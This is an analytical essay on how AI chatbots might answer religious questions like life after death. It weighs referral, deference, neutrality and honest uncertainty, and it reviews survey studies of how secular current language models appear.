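Under this proposal, a Sunni Muslim who asks about life after death still gets the doctrine, since 'Ayyad allows a model to pass on information. The referral comes when the question turns into one about her own duties:

"Islam teaches that God will raise and judge the dead. Scholars differ on whether you should make up the fasts your father missed before he died, and the answer may depend on why he missed them, so I suggest asking an imam or your local fatwa office."

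Hinduism has no single equivalent office, so the model could suggest that a Hindu user talk to a priest or a teacher from their own lineage. If a user has said nothing about their religion, the model could outline the main views and ask whether there is anyone whose guidance they trust on such things.

For some people, religious authorities are an obstacle to learning about scripture. One man in the study by Das and colleagues said that caste norms forbid him to touch certain scriptures because he is not a Brahmin. He uses AI "like a loophole" to learn what the books contain without handling them or being judged. Referring him to a priest instead of answering would take that access away. Another participant, by contrast, worried that people who once compared several books or visited a scholar now settle for one instant reply. A model can serve both participants by answering the question and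 adding a referral.

Some American researchers want models to recognise when religious help is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* quotes one of them, David Wingate, whose team studied how often models leave religion out. He says that models advise people with problems to talk to family, friends, a teacher or a therapist, but not to clergy of any faith.

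Axios also reports that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, warned that AI could erode human judgement. Supporters of referral can cite this, since a person who takes a doubt to a priest has to explain it and face questions about it. But a domineering priest can also replace someone's judgement with his own. The warning supports any practice that keeps users thinking for themselves, which could include a chatbot that gives its reasons and sources.

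### What religious leaders ask of developers

Religious leaders who address AI companies mostly do not ask for a model that agrees with believers. At a summit in Rome, Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, demanded that AI portray every faith accurately and respectfully, and he proposed a standing evaluation to check that it does (Gong, 2025, *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*). The evaluation would not favour one tradition over another or "belief over nonbelief". By May 2026 researchers had built such a test, the AllFaith Benchmark, with a public ranking of models. Church News (2026) reports that Gong repeated his demand in Athens that month.

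Navon, who wrote his critique after Anthropic asked for feedback, sees no reason for Claude to give personal opinions at all. He wants it to behave like a wise teacher who lays out the considerations and supports a "reasoned response" with sources. He does not ask Claude to give Jewish users Jewish answers, and he wants Anthropic to base its ethical guidelines on a global consensus as far as possible. On life after death, this would probably produce something like the neutral survey with citations, whatever the user's religion.

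Researchers in the university consortium behind the AllFaith Benchmark, to which Wingate belongs, want companies to handle religion "explicitly, with clearly defined and defensible policies" (quoted in Christian, *AI models overlook religion, but also favor some faiths*). A policy of neutrality could meet that demand as easily as one of deference.

In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint groups in New York for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that the partners hope to agree on norms that companies will abide by. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, cautioned that religious communities "see priorities differently". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called such efforts a distraction at best. The roundtable also could not speak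 for people who have no representative, such as the man who uses AI to get around his priests.

### When God tells a user to stop taking medication

Deference that accepts whatever believers say fails badly when a user writes, "God has told me to stop taking my medication." Deferring to the user's tradition usually avoids this problem, because traditions rarely take private revelations on trust. Sunni Muslims hold that prophecy ended with Muhammad. Catholics leave it to the Church to judge claimed revelations, and do not have to believe even the approved ones.

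Many traditions also rank the protection of life very high. Kadous lists it second among five ordered aims of Islamic law, after preserving the ethical system itself. Navon cites a ruling by the sixteenth-century rabbi Moshe Isserles that danger should be treated more strictly than religious transgression. Neither was writing about medication, and a determined reader could still argue from Kadous's ordering that obedience comes before health.

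Other traditions offer less protection. Christian Scientists have long preferred prayer to medical treatment, and some small churches teach that taking medicine shows a lack of faith. A model that answered within such a faith, or sent the user to its pastor, could contribute to a death. Matching a population offers no help either, since no poll asks whether God gave this instruction to this person. The limit therefore has to come from the developer's safety rules. A reasonable first reply might be:

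"Please don't stop or change the dose yet, because some medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly. Which medicine is it, and have you already missed any doses? Could you call your prescriber today and tell them what you've told me? I'd also like to know how this message came to you and how you've been sleeping. If you might hurt yourself or someone else, please call emergency services now."

The reply takes no position on whether God spoke. It would suit a user with epilepsy, who risks seizures, and a user with bipolar disorder, whose message from God may be an early sign of mania. It also follows a step Kadous recommends from Islamic practice, in which a mufti must establish the facts of a case, including the underlying question, before ruling on it.

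If the user then mentions being Muslim, the model can add what jurists say about preserving life and suggest seeing an imam as well as the doctor. It should be open about why it is doing so. Navon defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts someone's decision-making, even for that person's benefit, and quoting a verse only to get a patient to take a tablet comes close to that. An adult who understands the risk may still refuse treatment. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to voice concern about a legal but dangerous choice while respecting that the choice is the user's.

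### Shared belief and delusion

Psychiatrists have long faced the same problem. The glossary of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a false belief that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary, but excludes beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. By this standard, a Pentecostal's belief that God speaks to her is not in itself a delusion, because her congregation accepts such beliefs.

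Critics object that the exclusion makes a diagnosis of delusion depend on how many people share a belief, so the founder of a new religion would count as deluded until enough people joined. In 1999, Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues tested the boundary between religious belief and delusion by giving questionnaires about unusual beliefs to Druids, Hare Krishna devotees and psychiatric patients with delusions. The religious groups endorsed as many such beliefs as the patients and held them with as much conviction, but were much less distressed and preoccupied by them. This suggests that clinicians learn more from how a belief affects someone's life than from its content. A believer who feels led in prayer to ask her doctor about a lower dose differs from one who has not slept for four days and hears a voice giving orders, even if both belong to the same church.

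Developers' rules distinguish delusion from religious belief less carefully. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and told its models to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing "ungrounded" beliefs, a word that an atheist may think covers every religion. In one example OpenAI published that month, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the approved reply tells him that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert them. This is kind and probably helpful to him. Taken as a general claim, though, it also contradicts many Christians' belief that the Holy Spirit can put a thought into someone's mind, which DSM-5 would not count as a delusion. The reply could have denied only that aircraft were stealing his thoughts.

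A chatbot has only what the user types, so it cannot make the clinical distinction reliably. It can still respond to signs of danger, such as missed doses, lost sleep or commands to do harm, and it should respond to them the same way whatever the user's religion.

### Flattery, guesswork and dissent

A model that defers to users may flatter them. Das and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback tend to affirm what people already think. Some of their participants had seen this happen. When asked about caste, a model gave an idealised account based on personal qualities and duties, then shifted to assumptions about birth when the user reworded the question. Gong's speech contains a similar warning, that "made-to-order" truth is not truth.

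Fidelity to a tradition partly protects against sycophancy, because it sometimes requires the model to contradict the user. If a grieving Catholic writes that his church teaches that his unbaptised brother is certainly in hell, a faithful answer is that the Church makes no such judgement about any particular person. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes three habits that would help. The model should state the limits of any view it expresses, point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence, and change its position only in response to reasons. It should not change its account of Catholic teaching because the Catholic grows angry and repeats himself.

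Guesswork about a user's religion is easier to prevent. Language and names are unreliable clues, since both Muslims and Hindus speak Bengali, millions of Arabic speakers are Christians, and a name is better evidence of the parents' religion than of the person's own. A developer can tell its model to use only what users have said about themselves and to ask when religion matters. But the question can feel intrusive, and in some countries a stored record of the answer could be dangerous.

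Dissenters are harder to protect, because when a model gives "the Islamic view" or "the Hindu view", it usually gives the view of those with the standing to define it. A Bangladeshi participant told Das and colleagues that the textbook account of caste bore no resemblance to how people around him experience caste. The model can report disagreements within a faith, as Kadous advises, but he counts only disagreements among qualified authorities as legitimate, which leaves out the people those authorities exclude.

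The same problem is more acute when a user is leaving a faith. A young man writes that he comes from a devout Muslim family, has stopped praying, and wants to know whether there is life after death. He already knows what his community believes and is asking whether it is true. If the system answers with Islamic teaching on barzakh and judgement, it treats him as a member of a religion he may have left. If it cites a national average, he learns only what strangers think. If it refers him to an imam, he may find that too risky.

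## The case for honest uncertainty

The young man who has stopped praying wants to know whether there really is life after death. Supporters of honest uncertainty think a model should try to answer him. If its training has left it with a stable tendency to treat an afterlife as unlikely, it should say so when asked, give its grounds and say how unsure it is. A model that leans toward yes should do the same. On this view, a balanced survey misleads him if the model treats one side as far more probable. A warm "yes" in the language of Islam also misleads him if the model would tell the next user "no".

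### What Anthropic's constitution asks for

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should not tell even white lies. Its confidence should match the evidence and reasoning, even when an official body disagrees, and it should not express more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may therefore speak gently to a widow who asks about her husband, but it may not tell her anything it believes is false.

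Anthropic also discourages deliberately vague answers, though the rules on even-handedness allow Claude to openly decline to give an opinion. Anthropic thus forbids Claude from answering a question about the afterlife dishonestly but doesn't require it to answer. Supporters of honest uncertainty go further and argue that the model should reply when someone sincerely asks how it assesses the evidence, because its leaning will affect its other answers whether or not it discloses it.

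### Why naturalists and theists expect different answers

Naturalists, who think that nature is all there is, and theists, who believe in God, can both ask a model to follow the evidence. They expect it to end up in different places, mostly because they disagree about God. Probability theory gives the connection:

P(A) = P(A | G) × P(G) + P(A | not G) × P(not G)

Suppose a naturalist and a theist agree that an afterlife is 80% likely if God exists and 5% likely if not. If the naturalist thinks there is a 5% chance that God exists, the chance of an afterlife comes out at about 9%. If the theist thinks there is an 85% chance, it comes out at about 69%. These numbers are invented, and a Buddhist, who expects rebirth without a creator, would put the chance of an afterlife without God much higher than 5%.

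Naturalists hold that a model that leans toward answering no to supernatural questions is right. They define bias as departing from the evidence, which is different from departing from public opinion. A forecaster who keeps predicting dry weather in a desert is not biased against rain. If most Americans believe in an afterlife and most tuned models do not affirm one, as Kim and colleagues found with three small models, the gap may reflect the public's error.

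Naturalists point first to the mind's dependence on the brain. If damage to part of the brain can make the mind fail, believers in a surviving soul must explain why the mind should work again when the whole brain is gone. Naturalists also note that people once explained lightning, epilepsy and the variety of species by gods or spirits. Natural explanations replaced these one after another, and supernatural explanations have not replaced natural ones on any comparable scale. Finally, they argue that suffering is evidence against a good God, and that without a God the main reason to expect a resurrection disappears.

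Naturalists also point out that religious belief varies by place. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) quotes the medieval Muslim thinker al-Ghazali, who noticed that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims. If upbringing largely decides what people expect after death, the number of people who expect an afterlife is weak evidence that there is one. On this account, a developer that trained a model to match average public opinion would be training it to make mistakes.

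Theists reply that this case counts only some of the evidence. They argue that a creator is a better explanation than chance for why the universe exists and why its physical constants fall within the narrow range that allows life. They also appeal to religious experience. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that if something seems to a person to be present, it probably is, unless there is a special reason for doubt. Everyone relies on this principle when they see tables and trees, so a critic needs a reason not to apply it to experiences of God. Naturalists think they have one, since people in different religions report experiences that seem to support incompatible doctrines.

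The argument from the brain is also stronger against some beliefs than others. It weighs heavily against a soul that thinks without a body. But many Christians and Muslims expect God to raise the dead bodily, and a God who could do that could also restore the brain. A model response that cites neuroscience against "the afterlife" in general misses this distinction.

Alvin Plantinga denies that belief in God needs an argument to be rational. People rationally believe that other people have minds, or that they ate breakfast this morning, without inferring it from anything, and he holds that belief in God can be rational in the same way. He argues that if God exists, God has probably given people a faculty that produces this belief in suitable circumstances, so a critic cannot show that believers are irrational without first showing that God does not exist. Opponents object that members of almost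 any sect could defend their beliefs this way.

Even if Plantinga is right, his argument defends a believer's claim that God exists but does not justify the same claim from a language model. Nobody has suggested that a language model senses God, so its answer has to rest on other people's reports of doing so, weighed as evidence. His argument does give a reason for chatbots not to tell a believer that she is irrational because she cannot prove her faith.

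### Calibration and its limits

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated confidence implies. When she gives rain a 70% chance, it should rain about 70% of the time. For a model, the condition is P(claim is true | stated confidence is c) = c, and researchers test it on questions with known answers.

Suppose two models each answer ten chemistry questions and get eight right. The first gives every answer an 80% probability of being correct, which matches its results exactly, while the second gives every answer 100%. The Brier score, which *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes as a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16, and the second scores (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²)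 ÷ 10 = 0.20.

Now suppose the model gives life after death a 20% chance. Its score on that question is 0.04 if there is no afterlife and 0.64 if there is one, and nobody can say which. The philosopher John Hick pointed out that if there is an afterlife, the dead will find out, but if there is none, nobody ever will. The developer does not get a score in either case, so the 20%, unlike a weather forecast, has no record of success behind it. Good results in chemistry do not make up for this, because a model can be reliable on subjects where people could correct it and unreliable on one where they could not.

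Developers can still catch some failures. A model that assigns a 10% probability to life after death and 15% to rebirth is inconsistent, since rebirth is one form of life after death. Its estimate should stay roughly the same when a researcher rewords the question, and its factual premises, such as what studies of cardiac-arrest patients found, should be accurate. A model could pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong about whether there is life after death, so "I lean toward no, and I wouldn't put much trust in an exact figure" is usually a more honest answer than "20%".

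### What disagreement should do to confidence

Some philosophers think that disagreement is itself a reason for doubt. They call someone an epistemic peer if she is as likely as you are to judge a question correctly. Applied to the afterlife, their argument runs as follows:

1. Some people who believe in an afterlife and some who do not are epistemic peers with the same evidence.
2. In judging which of them has made the mistake, a person must set aside her own reasoning about the afterlife.
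3. Without that reasoning, she has no grounds for thinking that her peer is more likely to be wrong than she is.
4. She should therefore think that they are equally likely to be right.
5. So each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own, and neither should stay confident.

The second premise is meant to stop people from arguing in a circle ("he must be wrong, because he disagrees with me, and I'm right"). Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends it as part of what makes this view work and offers a simple case in its favour. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates $43 per person while the other calculates $45. Neither has any reason to trust her own answer more, so each should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

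Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the fourth step with the example of a horse race. Two equally good judges disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them may reasonably be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she could conclude, without checking any results, that she had been right in about 70 and was clearly the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, so he concludes that she should have started at 50%.

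The equal weight view is easy to apply when beliefs are expressed as numbers. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) takes an atheist who gives God's existence a probability of 0.1 and an agnostic who gives it 0.5. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.3.

Kelly thinks they should not. If the arguments support 0.1, and the atheist reached that number by reasoning well, the agnostic's mistake is a poor reason for the atheist to move halfway toward it. Kelly prefers the view that a person should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that a peer disagrees. He adds that the equal weight view makes sense only if a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence in each claim, which he doubts. Many philosophers share his doubt. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, 70% of those who answered the question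 thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

Christensen answers that majority well with the example of two doctors who have the same evidence about a dying patient. One is 65% confident in the theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident in it. If the first doctor admits that her colleague's figure is as reasonable as her own, she will find it hard to justify ordering the treatment.

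Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, also observes that many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who followed it would have to lose confidence in it. A later paper, *More Hope for Conciliationism*, describes the reception of such views as largely negative. A model therefore does not have to give equal weight to both sides of every disagreement, but when it takes a side, it should still explain to the user why able people on the other side are probably mistaken.

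### Who counts as a peer

Elga does not think his rule forces people to become agnostic about everything controversial. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to get the answer right, and therefore does not consider Beth her peer on this question. An atheist and a Catholic could dismiss each other's views on the afterlife in the same way, because they disagree about miracles, souls and God.

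It would be awkward for a model to discount believers because of assumptions about souls that it learned in training, since those assumptions are part of what is in dispute. If the developer tells it to set those assumptions aside as well, someone has to decide whose opinions count instead.

Professional philosophers seem a natural choice, but the PhilPapers survey shows that the result depends heavily on which philosophers are chosen. Of the 1,785 who took part in 2020, 67% accepted or leaned toward atheism and 19% toward theism. But *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a theist, stresses that 69.5% of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward theism. De Cruz reports a similar split in the earlier survey, published in 2014, in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers, though only 47 specialists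 answered.

Among philosophers who chose a side in 2020, about 78% favoured atheism and 22% theism, while the split among specialists was roughly the reverse. If a model used the theist share as its probability that God exists, then with the conditional figures used earlier (80% and 5%), it would give an afterlife about a 22% chance based on all philosophers and about 64% based on the specialists alone. Switching from all philosophers to the specialists would therefore change its answer to the young man from "probably not" to "probably".

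The theist's essay argues that the specialists are the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments most closely, while a logician may never have looked at them. The obvious objection is that believers are more likely to take up the subject. De Cruz surveyed 139 philosophers of religion, and 36% gave their religious identity or experience as a reason for entering the field. Over their lives, 12.2% had moved from belief to unbelief, often as undergraduates, and 9.4% from unbelief to belief. So the field's theist majority probably owes more to who enters it than to what they learn there. The larger number who lost their belief doesn't show that studying the arguments favours atheism, because far more of the respondents started out as believers than as unbelievers.

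The essay applies the same objection to philosophers in general. If undergraduates find philosophy hostile to religion, devout students will tend to leave, and the atheist majority will partly reflect who stayed. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from either poll how much each matters.

Both polls are also narrow. De Cruz's sample included four Jews and one Muslim, and the 2020 survey had no questions drawn from non-Western traditions and none about life after death. A model that derived its estimate from these polls would have almost no evidence about rebirth, which hundreds of millions of people expect. It can report the figures and explain why they conflict, but the conflict is a reason to be less sure, whichever way it leans.

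### Objections

Critics worry that honest answers would make everyone think alike, since users of the few leading models would hear much the same estimate. Elga's reasoning strengthens this worry. He holds that if 99 peers disagree with you, their judgment should far outweigh yours, but only if they judged independently. If most people took their view of the afterlife from one chatbot, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the chatbot's opinion alone.

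Supporters can answer that a survey of views repeated a billion times also shapes belief, because it teaches people that the question has no answer. They can reduce the danger by having the model share its view only when asked, explain its reasons so that users can judge them, and give the best case for the other side. These precautions are sensible, but they will not preserve much variety of belief if all the leading models lean the same way.

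Other critics deny that a model has a judgment to report. De Cruz relays a thought experiment from the philosopher Roger White about a pill that randomly lowers someone's confidence in a claim to 0.1 or raises it to 0.7. Someone who learns she has taken the pill should stop trusting her confidence. If a model leans toward answering no because reviewers liked a dry tone, its training worked rather like the pill.

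Upbringing influences people too, as al-Ghazali saw, and few conclude from this that nobody has real opinions about God. De Cruz herself thinks some such influences are more worrying than others. A reasonable test is whether the leaning responds to reasons. The model should be able to defend it, revise it when a user offers a better argument, and keep it when a user merely insists. Otherwise the model has no view to be honest about. Even a model that passes this test should mention its training as a reason for caution, much as a person might say "I was raised Catholic, so allow for that".

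The remaining worry is that a model can persuade people by expressing doubt. "I'm not certain, but I think it's unlikely" sounds modest, and people may trust it more than a flat denial. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post, quotes The Economist on an experiment by Jillian Fisher and others in which American Democrats became much more likely to take Republican positions after talking with a model that had a Republican slant. Republicans shifted in the same way after talking with a model that leaned Democratic. The effect was strongest when nobody had told the participants about the slant. A conversation about death may work differently from one about politics, but supporters of honest uncertainty can fairly say that the experiment favours disclosure. A model that states its leaning warns the user, though the warning may well leave some of the influence in place.

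### The answer this view would give

A model that leans toward no might tell the young man:

"I think probably not, but I'm far from sure. I think so mainly because memory, character and awareness depend so closely on the brain. The best reason to think I'm wrong is that there may be a God who can raise the dead, as some philosophers who have spent their lives on that question believe. Nobody can check how good my judgment is on this, and my training may have biased it. You don't have to settle it today. If it would help, I can give you the strongest case against my view, including what Muslim philosophers have argued."

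If the model leaned toward yes, it should answer him just as frankly and give the evidence from the brain as the best reason to think that answer is wrong.

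## How secular current models are when asked directly

A developer needs to know where its models stand now, whether it aims for neutrality, deference or honest uncertainty. The simplest way to find out is to ask models the questions that pollsters ask people. Most of the recent tests of this kind have produced secular answers, but the results vary a lot with the model and the questionnaire.

### The Economist's survey of 25 models

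In June 2026 The Economist published the answers of 25 leading models to the World Values Survey, which researchers have used since 1981 to ask people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs. Ten of its questions place each country on a map with two axes, and *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them. One axis runs from "survival" (a priority on security) to "self-expression" (a priority on personal freedom). The other runs from traditional to secular and draws on five topics:

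- how important God is in the person's life
- whether abortion can be justified
- how proud the person is of their country
- whether more respect for authority would be good
- whether children should learn obedience and religious faith, or independence and determination

Researchers combine the answers using factor analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to go together. In simplified form, a person's score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where z is how far an answer is from the average and w is the question's weight. A country's position is the average score of its people.

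Most of the models landed in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, where most Western democracies are. *More biases of AI models* interprets The Economist's chart as showing that the models are generally further out on both axes than those countries. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the exception. It scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country.

A model's developer and country of origin are poor guides to how secular it is. In *AI Worldviews* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, lie at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis, and that R1 is in almost the same place as OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries and found that American values persist in the Chinese models.

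The axis is also a poor measure of disbelief. A Quaker might pray every day but think abortion is sometimes justified, feel no special pride in her country, distrust authority and want her children to think for themselves. Four of her five answers would put her toward the secular end. The Economist also found that most models lean left in American terms, so some of their secular score could come from their politics.

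Even the question about God is ambiguous for a chatbot. A model might say that God is not important in its life because it has no life, regardless of whether it would say that God exists. The five topics do not include life after death, although the full survey has a question about it.

Still, models can give religious answers to the questionnaire. The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, which rated God as extremely important and described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". A program cannot be a citizen, so Talkie was answering as the people in its training text might have. The modern models may have been doing the same with more recent text.

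Each country's dot is an average of people who differ greatly. A model can therefore be more secular than the average Swede without being more secular than every Swede, and it can fall outside all the dots and still give answers that millions of people would give.

### How likely models find religious claims

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) asked six models about belief more directly. Guan took religious and scientific beliefs from an earlier survey of people and asked each model to rate its confidence in them from 1 ("not so confident") to 7 ("completely confident"). Answering as themselves, the models averaged between 2.10 and 3.38 for the religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for the scientific ones. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, all of which had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in November 2026.

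People in the original survey averaged 5.39 for the religious beliefs and 5.93 for the scientific ones. They rated only beliefs they had already said they held, so the average for the religious beliefs leaves out atheists' opinions. Comparing models with these people therefore exaggerates the gap between models and the public.

Guan also asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely six religious claims were. The claims were that God answers prayer, that God created the universe, that divine intervention sometimes causes events, that the soul leaves the body after death, that some form of life continues after death, and that there is a heaven. The table gives each model's average rating for these, for six scientific claims, and for eight claims that spirits caused events in an invented village.

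| Model | Religious claims | Scientific claims | Village spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 83 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 77 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 83 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 82 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 89 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | 84 | 0 |

Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the religious ratings on the seven-point scale are about 18 to 40, so the two methods roughly agree. Both suggest that the models doubt religious claims but do not rule them out. A convinced materialist would rate all six claims near zero, as the models do for the village spirits. An average of 36 is closer to the view of someone who thinks the claims are probably false but is far from sure.

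The averages could hide large differences between claims. A model might rate life after death at 60 and answered prayer at 10, and its developer would need to know that before having it report a leaning on either claim.

### Why models that doubt religion can be lenient toward it

Guan's other results are harder to reconcile with the view that models are simply secular. In one experiment, Guan asked the models to rate the credibility of meaningless New Age statements, such as one about "the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy", and attributed each statement to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study with the same statements, people in 24 countries found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale.

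Guan tested each model in two ways, once answering as itself and once playing real participants from the human study. In ten of the twelve results, the model found the spiritual leader more credible than the physicist, and in the other two it rated them about equally. Two models, answering as themselves, gave the physicist the lowest possible score every time and the spiritual leader between 4 and 7.

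But when Guan rewrote the statements with words from physics, such as "entropy" and "decoherence", and kept them just as empty, the physicist came out ahead in ten of the twelve results. The models seem to have favored the speaker who suited the vocabulary, rather than simply deferring to religion. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other statements might produce a different pattern.

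In the next experiment, a trusted expert shares a belief but, when asked how it works, replies either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery". People in the original study lost 0.61 points of confidence in their religious beliefs after either reply. They lost more confidence in their scientific beliefs, 1.00 points after "unknown" and 1.13 after "mystery".

When the models played those people, they started with about the same confidence. But "It's a mystery" left their religious confidence almost unchanged, with shifts between −0.25 and +0.09, while their scientific confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points. To measure the double standard, Guan compared how much worse "mystery" is than "unknown" in each area:

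(change in science after "mystery" − change in science after "unknown") − (change in religion after "mystery" − change in religion after "unknown")

For people, the averages give (−1.13 + 1.00) − (−0.61 + 0.61) = −0.13. Guan's full statistical model gives −0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, so the result can't be distinguished from zero. For the AI models, the figure ranged from −0.40 to −0.94.

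This leniency is compatible with low belief because how likely a claim is and what counts against it are separate questions. Someone who thinks heaven improbable can still accept "it's a mystery" as a reasonable reply from a priest, since many religions teach that God is beyond human understanding. The same person might expect a physicist to have a mechanism, or to be looking for one. Some believers would not welcome this leniency, such as a theologian who has spent years explaining a doctrine and may dislike being held to a lower standard than a chemist.

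The leniency might also reflect how the models portrayed the characters they were playing. The participants were mostly Christian Americans, and a model may portray such people as less troubled by mystery than they really are. When the models answered as themselves, the double standard was smaller, between −0.12 and −0.42. This smaller difference is hard to interpret because many of their religious ratings were already at 1 or 2 and had little room to fall.

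Another set of ratings largely avoids that problem. Guan asked three of the models how much the expert's reply threatened or devalued the belief and its field. The models judged "mystery" much more damaging to science than to religion, both when they played participants and when they answered as themselves. The gap was 1.17 to 3.17 points, compared with 0.30 for people. So role-play probably doesn't fully explain the double standard.

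### The village forecasters

Guan's last experiment tested whether a good record on ordinary matters makes someone credible about spirits. The models read about Harrow, an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, predict the state of the river each week. One has been right in 18 of the past 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of them then explains some local event. He might say, for example, that a summer fever starts in the goat pens, or that the spirits of the burial ground send it. Guan measured how much the record mattered as

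D = C(strong) − C(weak),

where C is how likely the model thinks the explanation is when the better or the worse forecaster gives it.

D was between 18 and 30 points for natural explanations in five of the six models. It was never more than 6 points for spiritual explanations. The sixth model, Llama, used the record almost only for new river forecasts.

A sensible person might do the same, since skill at reading a river is little evidence about ghosts. The models may also have rated spirits so unlikely that no witness could make a difference. To check this, Guan told the models that they had lived in Harrow all their lives and that everyone there knew the spirits were real. Their estimates for spiritual explanations rose to between 26 and 63. In four models, the record still mattered less for spirits than for natural causes, but in Qwen the difference disappeared.

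The models also penalised a forecaster for crediting a spirit. In one version, the better forecaster says he reads a marked post in the water, and in another he says the river spirit shows him what will happen. His record is the same in both, but every model gave it roughly 5 to 18 points less weight in the spirit version when he offered natural explanations. In Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the penalty was smaller when he credited an "intuitive sense" of the river than when he credited a spirit, so those models were not just penalising methods that nobody can check. This experiment had no human comparison, and people might react the same way.

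DeepSeek-V3's estimates for claims about God and the afterlife were 31.5 points higher when the speaker endorsing them, Oren or Teo, was the better river forecaster. Skill at forecasting rivers has almost no bearing on whether such claims are true, so DeepSeek's average of 45 for religious claims is weak evidence of a stable stance. Four of the other models moved by less than 5 points, and GPT-5 moved by about 11.

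### An earlier study that found religious models

In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to GPT-4-turbo and more than a dozen open models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small. The first was the Pew Research Center's religious typology, which uses 16 questions to sort Americans into seven groups, from "Sunday Stalwarts" to "Solidly Secular". Most of the models came out as somewhat or highly religious, though the team had expected secular answers. Only one model was Solidly Secular, and Meta's Llama 3 was among the "God-and-Country Believers".

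The second questionnaire, an online quiz with 133 statements, measures attitudes on ten scales, including pro- or anti-Catholic and atheistic or religious. The models were generally neutral or religious on the atheistic or religious scale. The results of the two questionnaires agreed moderately well.

The models' age and size may explain part of the conflict with Guan's results, but probably not all of it, because the three small models that Kim and colleagues tested also date from 2024 and mostly denied life after death. The questions probably matter too.

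Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions make little sense for a model, such as how often it attends religious services. A model has no true answer, so it may pick one that is common among people, and many people in the United States attend. Kim and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a standard question about God that includes the option "I don't believe in God now, but I used to".

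Politeness can also be mistaken for belief. Chatbots tend to be polite about every religion, so a model that is warm about Catholics, Hindus and Jews will look favourable to all three on the quiz. Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever a survey item says, causes a similar problem. If most items on a scale are religious statements, a model that agrees with everything will seem devout.

The team also recorded only each model's most probable answer, so a model that favors a religious option by 51 to 49 looks the same as one that chooses it every time. The study gives good reason to doubt that all models are secular on all questionnaires, but little reason to think that Llama 3 believed in God in any stable sense.

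### Questions about God, free will and the mind

Several people have given models the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which covers metaphysics more fully than opinion polls do. In January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five models how they would answer "if you had opinions". GPT-4o chose atheism and compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine what they do. Another model answered that physicalism probably rules out "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no experiences.

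*LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026), however, reports that models usually accept that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, meaning a special difficulty in explaining why brain activity comes with experience at all. Across five runs of the survey for each of several models, they accepted it in 90% of answers, compared with 62% of philosophers. The hard problem is the basis of one of the main arguments against materialism, but a materialist can still accept it, so this result does not show that models believe in souls.

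GPT-4o rejected immortality in four of its five runs, but the philosophers' question is whether one would choose to be immortal, not whether there is an afterlife. A person could say no and still expect to go to heaven.

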